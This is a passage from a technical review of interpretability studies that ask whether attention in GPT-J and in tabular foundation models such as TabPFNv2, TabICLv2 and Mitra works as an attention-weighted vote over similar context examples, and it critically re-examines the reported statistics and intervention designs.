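| Task | Match with GPT-J, best head for the task | Match with GPT-J, best head overall | Accuracy, GPT-J | Accuracy, best head for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.4% | 81.7% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| MNLI | 62.8% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 97.4% |
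| Rotten Tomatoes | 83.6% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Hate speech | 76.8% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 56.0% |
| Irony | 73.2% | 64.2% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| Offensive language | 76.8% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

In the MNLI row, the accuracies of the two sets of answers differ by 59 percentage points. If both sets are for the same test cases, they must disagree on at least 59% of them and can agree on at most 41%, but the row reports 62.8% agreement. Either the columns refer to different heads or different data, or one of the figures is wrong. The results for hate speech and offensive language are also identical wherever a head is involved, which suggests a copying error.

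GPT-J did little better than chance on the tweets, which makes the 74% match with its output hard to interpret. A model that is mostly guessing may give one answer most of the time. If GPT-J had answered "not hateful" for three tweets in four, always predicting "not hateful" would have matched its output 75% of the time. Han and colleagues don't report that baseline. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) credits them with reconstructing predictions "with high accuracy", which is fair for SST-2 but overstates the other results. It adds that the kernel structure emerges implicitly rather than by design.

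A comparison with ordinary sentence similarity somewhat supports the idea that attention favors the right class. Han and colleagues repeated the vote with similarities from two general-purpose sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. On SST-2, these votes were right 50.3% and 52.3% of the time, against 78.9% for GPT-J's best head. The head's weights evidently contain information about sentiment that general sentence similarity lacks. The comparison was uneven, though, because it used the best of 448 heads but only two encoders. The encoders' weights may also have been more evenly spread, which would shift their votes towards the most common label.

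### Whether the attention followed the truth or the prediction

The vote is right only when the context examples of the right class together receive more weight than the others. The best head's 86.4% is therefore indirect evidence that attention tracks targets on SST-2. But it doesn't show how much more weight the right class receives, since a 51% share produces the same vote as a 95% share. It also doesn't show whether the head favors the true class or the class that GPT-J is about to predict.

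With two classes, the published percentages can distinguish these possibilities if they come from the same test cases and GPT-J always answered with one of the two labels. If GPT-J was right in 89.6% of cases, the vote was right in 86.4%, and the two agreed in 89.2%, then both were right in 82.6% and both were wrong in 6.6%. GPT-J was wrong in 10.4% of cases, so the vote shared about 63% of its errors. The conflicting figures in the tables give 69%, and those for Rotten Tomatoes give 72%.

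When GPT-J was wrong, its best head usually put more weight on examples with the wrong label. This would be expected if attention follows the model's prediction, or if the prediction follows attention, but not if the head finds the right class independently of the prediction. Some of the effect is due to selection, since Han and colleagues chose the head for its agreement with GPT-J.

To find out what kind of similarity attention measures, they correlated each head's attention with prediction similarity, which is computed from each text alone, rather than with target similarity. They concede that the correlations are not high, and suggest that next-token probabilities keep only part of the information that the kernel uses. Their main evidence is that a map of the correlations across layers and heads looks much like the map of how well each head reproduces GPT-J's answers, but they report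 no statistic for that resemblance. If they pooled pairs from different test examples into one correlation, differences between test examples could also have affected the result.

Even a high correlation with prediction similarity wouldn't show whether attention tracks target similarity, because prediction similarity depends only on the two texts, whereas the target depends on the task. For example, much the same words could follow "a charming film set in Paris" and "a dull film set in Paris", so their prediction similarity is probably high. They have different targets if the labels are sentiments, but the same target if the labels are the cities where the films are set. Prediction similarity is the same in both tasks, so an experiment that measures only this can't show whether attention changes with the task. It also can't show whether attention favors examples with the right label among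 those with equal prediction similarity.

Han and colleagues also looked for the components of kernel regression inside the attention heads. They fitted linear models to recover a context example's label from the value vectors, and GPT-J's most likely next token for that example's text from the key vectors. Both worked best at or near the position that received the most attention, usually the label token. Recovering the label there is unsurprising, since the token is the label. The result for the keys matters more because it shows that information about the preceding text reaches the vectors that attention compares, but it doesn't show that the attention score depends on this information. A key at the label token can also contain the label itself, whereas the theorem's kernel depends only on the texts.

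### Example order, random labels and similar examples

Han and colleagues concede that kernel regression doesn't explain why the order of the context examples affects a language model's answers, or why models often stay accurate when the context labels are random. They attribute both to the model also relying on implicit reasoning and cues in the text.

A kernel that depends only on two texts can't account for the order of the examples, but GPT-J's attention can vary with order because the model uses rotary position embedding. Suppose three context examples match the test text equally well, but the last one's attention score is higher by 1 because it is closest to the test text. The weights are then about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so the last example outweighs the other two combined. If its label differs from theirs, moving it to the front can reverse the answer. Sensitivity to order therefore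 counts against the theorem's kernel, but not against the broader claim that the model averages labels by attention.

The reply is weaker for random labels, because an unspecified second ability could explain any answer that the vote gets wrong, but it still implies a prediction. Suppose that with random labels GPT-J were still right in 80% of cases while the vote fell to 50%. The vote could then match GPT-J's output in at most 70% of cases, well below 89%. If the match instead stayed near 89%, the head would have to favor examples whose labels fit the answer, regardless of their texts. Han and colleagues report the reconstruction only for ordinary prompts.

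They also say their theory explains why it helps to fill a prompt with examples similar to the test text. Kernel regression predicts this benefit because choosing similar examples amounts to using a narrower neighbourhood. But Tang, Peng and Huang (2025), in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, derive the same benefit for a method that involves no vote. Their method takes vectors from a language model, fits one set of coefficients to the context examples by least squares and applies them to the test text. A factor in their error bound is smallest when the test text's vectors match those of the context as a whole. This similarity comes from the model's vectors rather than its attention, and it doesn't involve the context labels. Because this method also benefits from similar examples, that benefit is poor evidence for retrieval.

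### What label tokens contribute

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) reports that label words collect information from the context examples in shallow layers, and that deep layers use the label words to make the prediction. This is equally consistent with retrieval and pooling. If each label token already contains the gist of its review, the model could compare the test review with those tokens, or it could average them without any comparison.

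*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference* (2024) proposes a circuit that compares the test text with the context examples. The model first encodes each text in the vector of the token just before the label. It then merges each context example's encoding with its label. Finally, it retrieves the merged vectors that are similar to the encoded test text and copies them into the test example's representation. The paper reports evidence for each step in large language models. It also uses the circuit to study why later examples have more influence on the answer.

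Merging text and label makes the word "similar" ambiguous. As a simplification, suppose the key of context example $i$ is a sum of a text part $t_i$ and a label part $l_i$. The dot product with the query vector $q$ then splits:

$$q \cdot k_i = q \cdot t_i + q \cdot l_i .$$

The first term is high for examples with similar texts. The second is the same for every example with a given label, and it can be high regardless of the examples because a language model learns the meanings of words such as "positive" in pretraining. The vector for a glowing review may therefore match the word "positive" directly. Suppose a prompt has two positive and two negative examples, the text terms are all zero, and the label term, already divided by $\sqrt d$, is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The examples labeled "positive" then get 73% of the attention, even if the labels are shuffled among the texts.

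In that case the scores would track target similarity without any comparison between reviews. This is rarely possible in tables, where class labels are usually arbitrary codes. It might also explain part of the robustness to random labels that Han and colleagues could not account for. Anyone measuring retrieval of similar examples in a language model should therefore repeat the measurement with label words that have no meaning for the task.

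Other findings suggest that much of the attention to labels serves a simpler purpose. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* concludes from correlations between measures of each head that induction heads are mainly involved in recognizing which labels are possible. A head can do this by attending equally to every label, which would make "positive" and "negative" more likely than all other words without favoring one over the other. Such heads would produce the concentration on label tokens that Han and colleagues saw, but not a vote as accurate as the one on SST-2.

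Label averaging can't fully explain in-context learning. Given "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and then "Peru:", a language model can answer "Lima", which is not one of the labels in the context. In a classification prompt, the correct label normally does appear in the context, so we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model copied it.

None of these findings directly measures how well query-key scores track the true targets. Work on "retrieval heads" in newer models does not measure this either, because the term refers to exact copying. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a short passage in a long document and asked models to repeat it. They count a head as retrieving at a given step if the token it attends to most is in the hidden passage and matches the token the model produces. This definition does not involve labels or similarity between examples.

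Their results still matter for anyone looking for the head that retrieves. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met the definition at an average step, but 238 met it at some point. In Qwen3 8B, the figures were about 20 and 415 out of 1,152. Lin and colleagues then masked the heads that were retrieving at each step. Masking up to 20 of them reduced Llama's accuracy from 100% to zero, even though other heads began to copy the passage in their place. Masking as many heads from a fixed list of the best retrievers did much less damage. That comparison favors the heads chosen at each step, because Lin and colleagues selected them for pointing at the token the model had just produced.

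If classification works in a similar way, different test reviews may depend on different heads. Han and colleagues report the single best head for a dataset, which would then describe only some of the model's predictions.

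## Observation and intervention in tabular foundation models

Retrieval is easier to test for in tabular models than in language models, because each context example has its own row and class labels rarely have a meaning from pretraining. Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 classification datasets of 150 to 2,000 rows and on ten regression datasets. On the real datasets, they used 80% of the rows as context examples and the rest as test examples. The three classifiers are almost equally accurate, at 85.4%, 86.4% and 86.0%, and TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 give the same answer 93% of the time, but their attention patterns differ greatly.

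The study combines measurements of attention with three interventions. Flattening makes all the attention weights in a layer equal. Knockout sets the output of a component, such as a layer's feed-forward network, to zero. Activation patching copies some internal vectors from a run on a clean input into a run on a corrupted one, then measures how much of the original prediction returns.

### What attention in TabPFNv2 correlates with

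TabPFNv2's attention between rows is sharpest at layer 9 (the tenth of twelve, counting from 0) on all 49 datasets. The largest weight there averages 0.925, which suggests that each test example attends almost entirely to one context example. But Biloš and colleagues also report that entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread, averages 1.756 at this layer, down from 3.126 in the first. If one of 1,600 context examples has 92.5% of the attention, the entropy cannot exceed about 0.8 nats, or 1.2 bits, so the two figures can't be averages over the same attention patterns. Perhaps 0.925 is the largest weight across several heads, in which case a typical head spreads its attention more widely.

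A chart in the paper shows that most of the attention at layer 9 falls on context examples of the test example's own class, but the text gives no number. A majority could mean very little, because the more common class in the binary datasets averages 68% of the rows, and with that split uniform attention would put about 57% on the same class.

The results for input similarity are more precise. Biloš and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the attention weights in the target column's stream and closeness in the raw features. The correlation was positive on 45 of the 49 datasets, with a median of 0.32, and half of the datasets fell between 0.20 and 0.48. They also used regressions to measure how much of the variation in the weights each kind of similarity explains.

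| Predictor of the layer-9 attention weights | Mean share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Distance in the raw features | 0.22 |
| Distance between layer-8 representations | 0.48 |
| Full set of predictors | 0.60 |

The paper describes the full set in two ways. In one table, it is a learned bilinear similarity, which would mean a score of the form $h_i^\top M h_*$ with a fitted matrix $M$ and the layer-8 vectors $h_i$ and $h_*$. In the appendix that reports the same 0.60, it is a linear regression on three kinds of input similarity and the layer-8 distance. A query-key score is itself a bilinear function of the vectors that reach the attention step, so a fitted bilinear form should come close to reproducing the scores. A result of 0.60 would therefore be disappointing for a bilinear form, but it is quite good for four simple measures of similarity.

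Neither description includes target similarity as a predictor, so we can't tell whether attention tracks it beyond what the other similarities explain. We can't tell from the layer-8 distance either, because a context example's representation can contain its label.

### How well the vote reproduces TabPFNv2

The attention-weighted vote of Biloš and colleagues averages the six heads of layer 9 and gives class $c$ the probability

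$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\alpha_i^{(h)},$$

where $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives context example $i$. The average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own probabilities hides a decline from 0.93 for two classes to 0.88 for three to eight and 0.80 for ten. The explanation they offer is that the feed-forward networks in the last three layers do more of the work when there are many classes.

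When one class dominates, correlations this high can arise without any matching, because both the vote and the model assign most of the probability to the common class whatever the test example is. On a dataset of bank customers in which 88% of the rows belong to one class, the correlation is 0.976, only 1.46 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. Across all 49 datasets, the gap averages 6.8 standard deviations, so uneven classes do not explain the overall result.

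The vote's accuracy is better evidence on target similarity, because the vote is correct only when the true class receives the most attention. It is correct for 80.4% of test examples, whereas always choosing the most common class would be correct for 50%. This is the strongest evidence in the study that TabPFNv2's attention tracks targets. But a vote among the ten nearest neighbours in the raw features reaches 77.6% on the same datasets. Most of the tracking could therefore come from input similarity, since the attention vote is only 2.8 percentage points more accurate.

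TabPFNv2 is right on 85.4% of test examples and the vote on 80.4%, and the two agree on 87.4%. The vote must therefore also be wrong on at least 74% of the examples that TabPFNv2 gets wrong. As with GPT-J, the attention appears to follow the prediction rather than the true class, but these shared errors don't show that it depends on the prediction. By the same arithmetic, TabICLv2 is also wrong on at least 74% of the examples that TabPFNv2 gets wrong, even though it never sees TabPFNv2's attention or predictions. Many of these examples probably resemble rows of another class in every recorded column, like the house with the unrecorded garden. The shared errors do suggest that the attention doesn't find the right class when the features point to another one.

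The vote matches the model's choice of class better than its confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.043 for the model and 0.201 for the vote. Biloš and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful reconstruction: a correlation of at least 0.85, accuracy within three points of the model's, strong agreement beyond chance, and survival of an intervention. They count 40 of the 49 datasets as passing for TabPFNv2. But the vote's average accuracy gap is five points, which exceeds their three-point limit. They judge Mitra to fall short with a gap of 4.5 points, so by the same standard TabPFNv2's vote falls short too.

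Averaging over heads also hides large differences between them. One experiment measured how strongly each head's votes correlated with the model's probabilities on ten datasets. A separate experiment measured how much accuracy fell when each head's output was set to zero.

| Layer-9 head | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Average accuracy lost without the head (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
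| 0 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.62 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.0 |

On some datasets, heads 1 and 4 give more weight to the class that the model doesn't predict. This would fit the account of opposing heads if a layer subtracted their output, but removing head 4 doesn't change accuracy. Head 5's vote closely matches the model's probabilities on most of the ten datasets, yet the model performs as well without it, perhaps because head 0 supplies the same information.

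### What flattening layer 9 establishes

Flattening attention in layer 9 of TabPFNv2 cut accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488 on a panel of ten classification datasets, according to an appendix. The starting accuracy is higher than the 0.854 for all 49 datasets because this experiment used only those ten. The reduced accuracy matches the baseline of always predicting the most common class only approximately, because that baseline is averaged over all 49 datasets.

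The result shows that TabPFNv2 needs unequal attention weights at layer 9, but not that those weights are enough to produce the prediction or that the model uses them to average labels. The value vectors could carry something other than labels, and later layers could transform it. Part of the damage may also come from the intervention, because the later layers receive an input unlike anything in pretraining. A useful control would be to give each test example the attention weights of another test example. This would keep the weights equally sharp and remove only the match between examples.

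To test sufficiency, one would leave layer 9 alone and flatten attention everywhere else. Biloš and colleagues give this as an example of their fourth condition, but the evidence they list for TabPFNv2 is the collapse after flattening layer 9, which again tests necessity. A more demanding test would move attention from one class to another in small steps and check whether the predicted probabilities change as the vote implies.

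Knockouts provide further evidence against sufficiency. Zeroing the feed-forward network in a single layer reduced accuracy to 0.415 on the same ten datasets, and Biloš and colleagues conclude that layer-9 attention is necessary but not sufficient. They also report that removing one block has little effect at almost every layer, but they measured this differently. For that result, they removed a component and then trained a new linear classifier on the layer-9 vectors, which tests whether information about the class is still there. The 0.415 figure is the accuracy of the model's own output, which also depends on the remaining layers being able to use that information.

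The difference is clearest with a frozen classifier, which is trained on the intact network and applied unchanged after the knockout. Removing the first layer's feed-forward network lowers the frozen classifier's accuracy at layer 9 of TabPFNv2 from 0.780 to 0.404, although a newly trained classifier still does better than chance. The first layer seems to set the input format that later layers depend on. Attention at layer 9 can therefore look like the whole mechanism even though the similarity it uses is built up over nine layers.

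Activation patching adds little in this study because the result was guaranteed. Biloš and colleagues shuffled the context labels, which reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.497, then copied in the clean vectors at layer 0, 5 or 9. Accuracy returned to exactly 0.874 each time. If every vector at one layer is clean, all later layers compute exactly what they did in the clean run, so accuracy recovers fully whichever layer is patched. The same applies to other work that patches every vector at a layer.

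The one exception is the last stage of TabICLv2's column network, which compresses each row into a single vector. Patching there recovered only 4% of the loss. Biloš and colleagues connect this to the stage's role as a bottleneck. A simpler explanation is that the model adds the shuffled labels again between this stage and the row-level layers.

### TabICLv2's attention and the right class

In TabICLv2, the vote uses the row-level layer with the sharpest attention on each dataset. Its average accuracy is 0.470, below the 0.499 from always choosing the most common class. The shortfall is larger on some datasets. On a set of handwritten digits with ten equally common classes, the vote is right 4.3% of the time, compared with 10% for a constant answer. On a synthetic dataset with four classes, it is right 8% of the time.

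Attention unrelated to the classes should perform near chance. Results this far below chance suggest that the layer systematically gives more weight to examples of the wrong classes. If so, the scores contain information about the target, but with the opposite sign. Another measurement supports this interpretation. Biloš and colleagues measured the attention on examples of the same class and subtracted the amount expected from how close those examples are in feature space. The difference was not positive on any of the 49 datasets and was significantly negative on 43.

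The study also reports rank correlations between TabICLv2's attention weights and the distances between raw features, between representations, and between the vectors that encode the labels. All were below 0.08 in every row-level layer. The correlation with distance between label vectors is the closest the study comes to correlating attention with target distance. It is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which label it assigns to a test example, and a value below 0.08 could be clearly negative. The study doesn't report how query-key scores correlate with target distance for TabPFNv2 or Mitra.

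TabICLv2's attention still matters. Flattening a single row-level layer lowers performance by at most about two points on average, but flattening several layers at once lowers it more.

| Flattened layers in TabICLv2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.862 |
| First six | 0.789 |
| Last six | 0.737 |
| All twelve | 0.572 |

The layers can evidently substitute for one another.

Much of the classification is done before these layers. A linear classifier on their input vectors reaches 0.812, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the first layer's output reaches 0.824. TabICLv2 adds label information in the column network, so the early vectors may reflect which features separate the classes in this table.

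At the end of the network, the prototype readout reaches an accuracy of 0.854, five nearest neighbours among the same vectors reach 0.856, and a linear classifier reaches 0.859. Biloš and colleagues take the prototype readout as the model's rule, which would fit the hypothesis that TabICLv2 pools examples by class. However, these accuracies can't distinguish pooling from other rules, because almost any sensible rule gives the same answers when the classes form tight, separate clusters. The class means also give poor probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.463 against 0.042 for the model. In TabICL versions 1 and 1.1, class means again come close to the model's accuracy (0.828 and 0.830, against 0.852 for both models), while the vote reaches 0.590 and 0.626.

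TabICLv2 depends on the context labels. Shuffling them among the examples reduces accuracy to chance, but cyclically renaming the classes has almost no effect. Neither test shows whether changing one label alters the weight of another.

### Mitra and the exchange of readouts

Mitra resembles TabPFNv2. In version 1, attention at layer 9, averaged over heads and columns, gives a vote with an accuracy of 0.815 and a correlation of 0.89 with the model's probabilities, measured on one random split per dataset. In version 1.1, the vote is most accurate at the last layer, at 0.810 on 42 datasets. The same architecture can therefore form its vote at different depths, depending on how it was trained.

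Attention in Mitra's separate label slot gives a worse vote than attention averaged over all columns at every layer, reaching about 0.74 at most. Biloš and colleagues suggest that attention between columns mixes label and feature information within each row, which makes the average more reliable than any single column.

Zeroing the output of row attention in every layer of Mitra cut accuracy from 0.95 to 0.08 on a dataset about whether a balance tips left, tips right or stays level. About 46% of the examples tip left, 46% tip right and 8% stay level, so the model probably answered "level" every time. Zeroing is less informative than flattening because it prevents labels from reaching the test examples, which would make any model that learns from context fail.

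To check whether the readouts are specific to each model, Biloš and colleagues applied every readout to all three networks.

| Network | Its own output | Attention-weighted vote | Five nearest neighbours | Prototype readout | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

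The contrast between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 is too large to be an accident of the datasets, but some of it depends on which layer is used. In TabPFNv2, the alternatives to the vote use the final layer, where a linear classifier does much worse than at layer 9 (0.602 against 0.780). Choosing the vote's layer separately for each dataset raises TabICLv2's vote from 0.470 to 0.601, which is still far below the model's own score. Mitra's vote leads nearest neighbours by less than three points, so the case for calling it a voting model rests on a fairly small difference.

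### Numerical targets

For regression, the vote is the attention-weighted mean of the context labels. In TabPFNv2's regression model, the correlation between the vote and the model's predictions is between 0.80 and 0.97 on nine of the ten datasets. On the tenth, a dataset of forest fires, the correlation is −0.58, and the model predicts no better than the mean.

In regression, attention is much less concentrated than in classification. The largest weight at layer 9 is about 0.26, and on most datasets the sharpest layer is 6 or 7. Flattening layer 9 reduces the share of variance explained from 0.79 to 0.59, so the model keeps about three quarters of its performance. Biloš and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to attention that was already close to uniform. Near-uniform attention can't be the whole explanation, because small departures from uniform weights produced the entire prediction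 in the linear-regression models of He and colleagues. Other layers of TabPFNv2 probably supply much of what is needed for regression.

A high correlation is also weak support for averaging. A vote that predicts 17, 18 and 19 when the model predicts 8, 18 and 28 has a correlation of 1 with the model, although two of its three predictions are off by 9. This happens in practice with TabICLv2's regression model. In its last row-level layer, the vote has a correlation of 0.67 with the model's predictions and 0.64 with the true targets, but explains only 9% of the variance. For TabPFNv2's regression vote, the paper gives correlations but no comparable measure of how close the values are.

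In TabICLv2, the vote's correlation with the true targets changes sign across layers. It is 0.65 at layer 9 and −0.49 at layer 4. Test examples with high targets therefore tend to draw on context examples with low labels at layer 4. The model still explains about 80% of the variance, so a negative correlation in a middle layer doesn't prevent good predictions.

Flattening any single layer from the fourth onwards leaves that figure at 0.64 or higher, but flattening the first layer reduces it to 0.03 and flattening the second reduces it to 0.19. In this model, selective attention matters most in the early layers, where the correlation between the vote and the targets is weak or negative.

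### Flipping the labels of central examples

If a model predicts by a vote, wrong labels on influential context examples should be especially damaging. Biloš and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the most central 15% of context examples (those close to many others). They define centrality in one place by the average distance to neighbours and in another by how often an example appears among the neighbours of others in the model's layer-9 vectors. They ran the attack on 24 datasets and compared the three models with two conventional models, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small feed-forward network, both refitted to the same corrupted labels.

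| Model | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 3.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 3.3 |
| Mitra | 2.8 |
| Refitted XGBoost | 4.8 |
| Refitted feed-forward network | 2.8 |

They take the losses of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 to confirm the readouts, because both models lose more than the feed-forward network. But XGBoost, which has no attention, loses more than either. The 95% intervals for TabPFNv2 (2.2 to 5.7 points) and the feed-forward network (1.6 to 4.0) also overlap heavily. Mitra, one of the two models they describe as voting, does no worse than that network. Any method that learns from labels suffers when the labels in the densest part of the data are wrong, so this attack can't be used to distinguish voting from other ways of learning.

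The attack also chooses rows by their position among the other rows, not by the attention they receive from a particular test example. A much more direct test of the vote would flip the labels of the rows a test example attends to most, and compare the result with flipping the labels of rows that are equally close to it but receive little attention.

A second attack replaces each value with its rank in its column, to erase the distances that similarity depends on. TabPFNv2 loses 8.0 points, TabICLv2 10.1 and XGBoost 7.6. The rank attack must have changed more than distances, because decision trees use only the order of values and XGBoost lost nothing under another transformation that preserved the order. The attack gives tied values different ranks, which would scramble columns with few distinct values, so it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either.

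### Attention heads in TabPFN-2.5

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, intervened on single heads of the TabPFN-2.5 regression model, which has 18 layers with three heads each. They studied attention between features within a row, not attention between rows, so their results don't directly show which context examples the model retrieves, but they do show that attention patterns can be misleading.

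The experiments used two synthetic tasks. The target in the first is $ab + c$ for three random features, and in the second it is the square of the sum of 50 random features. On the first task, removing head 2 in the first layer (layer 0) had the largest effect, changing the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations. On the second, the largest effect was 0.074 standard deviations, from removing head 2 in the second-last layer (layer 16). A head's importance at a given layer can evidently depend on the task, although two tasks are too few to show what determines it.

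On the first task, heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 had equally concentrated attention, with an entropy of 0.22, where 1 is uniform. Removing head 2 had the largest effect in the experiment, while removing head 0 had almost none. Concentrated attention is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter, whichever items the attention compares.

Gupta and colleagues patched whole layers, recovered about 100% at every depth, and inferred that the representation is highly distributed. That doesn't follow, because a complete patch would restore the output however the model stored the information. Patching single heads avoids this problem but has others. On the second task, the largest effect of patching head 1 was to move the prediction away from the clean value by 25.5% of the gap. They attribute this to a clash between the clean vector and the corrupted vectors around it.

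Gupta and colleagues also looked for a fixed direction in the model's internal vectors that represents multiplication. They subtracted the average vector for an additive task from the average for the multiplicative one, then added the difference to new examples. Two separate samples gave similar directions (cosine 0.71), but adding the direction did not improve predictions. They conclude that TabPFN infers the task from the context each time rather than storing it as a reusable vector. This is some evidence against task identification of the kind found in small networks trained on Markov chains. But the experiment covered only one task and one way of finding a direction, and it would have missed a nonlinear representation of the task.

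### A summary of the context in ConTextTab

Aßmann, in *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects*, studied attention between rows and between columns in ConTextTab, a tabular model with a separate vector for each cell. The task has two features and a straight boundary between two classes, at a different angle in each table. The best possible method is known exactly. It estimates the direction $\hat n$ perpendicular to the boundary and the threshold $\hat\theta$, then classifies a test example by the sign of

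$$x_*\cdot\hat n - \hat\theta .$$

Patching located the two steps in different kinds of attention. Row attention in the first layer extracts the direction and the threshold. This extraction is spread over all twelve heads, and no single head is indispensable. Attention between columns then gradually compares the test example with the boundary, and the last three of the twelve layers account for 0.588 of the causal effect.

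This looks much more like pooling the context first and comparing later than like a late vote over similar examples. Suppose a test house lies far from the boundary, on the side where houses sell slowly. Once the model has $\hat n$ and $\hat\theta$, it can classify the house without finding a similar sold house, and the query-key scores in the last layers need not be higher for houses that sold slowly. But a summary of the context is most useful when the boundary is straight, because three numbers then describe the whole task. On a table with irregular clusters, the same model might rely more on individual rows.

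### Class separation across six models

Rezaei Balef and colleagues measured how similar the representations of same-class examples are in the first TabPFN, TabPFNv2, TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and two sizes of LimiX. They used 49 binary classification datasets, 34 of them with at most 500 rows. At each layer they drew 100 random pairs of examples, computed cosine similarities, and compared pairs from the same class with pairs from different classes. The gap between the two kinds of pairs generally grows with depth in all six models. It is already large in the early layers of the smaller LimiX model, and it jumps at layer 5 in TabPFNv2.

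Unlike most of the measurements of TabPFNv2's attention, the separation gap uses the true classes. It shows that representation similarity comes to track target similarity as the vectors pass through the network. It doesn't show that query-key scores do too, because the query and key projections can discard the directions that separate the classes. In TabICLv2, for example, the final vectors cluster by class, but attention tends to give more weight to other classes.

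Biloš and colleagues found that a linear classifier can first recover the class in TabPFNv2 at layer 9, which seems to conflict with the jump at layer 5. The difference may be due to their training the classifier on the vectors of labelled context examples and testing it on those of unlabelled test examples. Such a classifier can learn to read the label that a context example already contains, which doesn't help with a test example. In most layers before the ninth, it does worse than always choosing the most common class. The jump at layer 9 could then mark where label information reaches the test examples in the same form as in the context examples, which is what we would expect if attention copies labels there.

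Rezaei Balef and colleagues avoided the problem by training their classifiers on unlabelled rows. They also trained a separate copy of each model's final decoder for every layer, and these decoders already predicted well from early layers in all six models. This complicates the interpretation of TabPFNv2's vote, because the alignment of layer-9 attention with the targets could partly result from an early prediction. Measuring the layer-9 scores after removing the provisional prediction from the test example's vector would help show whether it does, but neither study does this.

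They also built a model that applies a single layer repeatedly. It has 20% of the parameters of a six-layer model and performs about as well. This is consistent with similarity building up through repeated refinement, but it doesn't show that the larger pretrained models work this way.

### Where the studies agree

The experiments cover different models and different kinds of attention.

| Study | Models | What it examines | Data |
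|---|---|---|---|
| Biloš and colleagues | TabPFNv2, TabICLv2, Mitra 1 and 1.1, with some checks on TabICL 1 and 1.1 | Mainly attention between rows | 49 classification and 10 regression datasets |
| Gupta and colleagues | TabPFN-2.5, regression | Attention between features | Two synthetic formulas |
| Aßmann | ConTextTab | Attention between rows and between columns | Synthetic tables with a straight class boundary |
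| Rezaei Balef and colleagues | TabPFN 1, 2 and 2.5, TabICL, two LimiX models | Representations and decoders at each layer | 49 binary datasets in the main experiments |

The most consistent finding is that early layers matter. Knocking out the first layer does more damage than knocking out any other in both TabPFNv2 and Mitra, and ConTextTab extracts the class boundary in its first layer. In TabICLv2, the last stage of the column network is crucial, and it comes before all twelve row-level layers. Measuring only the layer with the sharpest attention would miss these steps.

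However, the studies found that ConTextTab uses the context mainly in its first layer, while TabPFNv2 uses it mainly in a late layer. Biloš and colleagues also cite two studies that used synthetic tasks. A 2025 study by Hu and Ghelichi found that signal separates from noise in the late layers of TabPFNv2, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* traced the logic of its tasks to the middle layers. A late layer that separates signal from noise could supply a similarity measure unaffected by irrelevant columns, which would help attention track targets better than raw distance does. Nobody has yet tested that link by adding noise columns and measuring the change in the layer-9 scores.

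The evidence for a vote over similar rows therefore comes from TabPFNv2 and Mitra. Biloš and colleagues left out TabPFN-2.5 and 2.6 because of their licences, and the other two groups experimented on TabPFN-2.5 but did not examine its attention between rows. The TabPFN-2.5 classifier has 24 layers instead of 12, so even if it uses a similar vote, there is no reason to expect it at layer 9.

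## Tests that change the labels or query beyond the examples

An attention-weighted vote describes a prediction for one set of labels. It leaves open whether the weights would stay the same if house A had sold for a different price. In kernel regression with a fixed kernel they would, and in least squares too, because both methods have the form

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i a_i(x_*, X)\, y_i ,$$

where $X$ stands for the features of all the context examples. This is fixed-weight prediction. The features determine the offset $b$ and every weight $a_i$, and the labels only supply the values. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, raising the price of house C by 10 always raises the prediction by 0.9, whatever C sold for originally and whatever A and B sold for.

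A model can depart from this in two ways. It might cap every price at 25 before averaging, so that raising C's price from 30 to 40 has no effect, while A and B count as much as before. Or it might give C's price of 30 little weight as an outlier when A and B sold for 10 and 12, but more weight once B's price rises to 28. In the second case, B's label changes how much C's label counts, which is joint label processing.

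Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested which of these descriptions fits five tabular foundation models. They start from label sensitivity, the first derivative of the prediction with respect to one context label. In a fixed-weight model, the sensitivity to label $i$ is simply $a_i$, so it doesn't move when another label changes, and all the second derivatives

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial y_j} = \frac{\partial^2 \hat y}{\partial y_i\,\partial y_j}$$

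are zero. It is tempting to conclude that a nonzero second derivative rules out fixed weights. For tabular models that conclusion is wrong, because of a preprocessing step.

### Why ordinary second derivatives mislead

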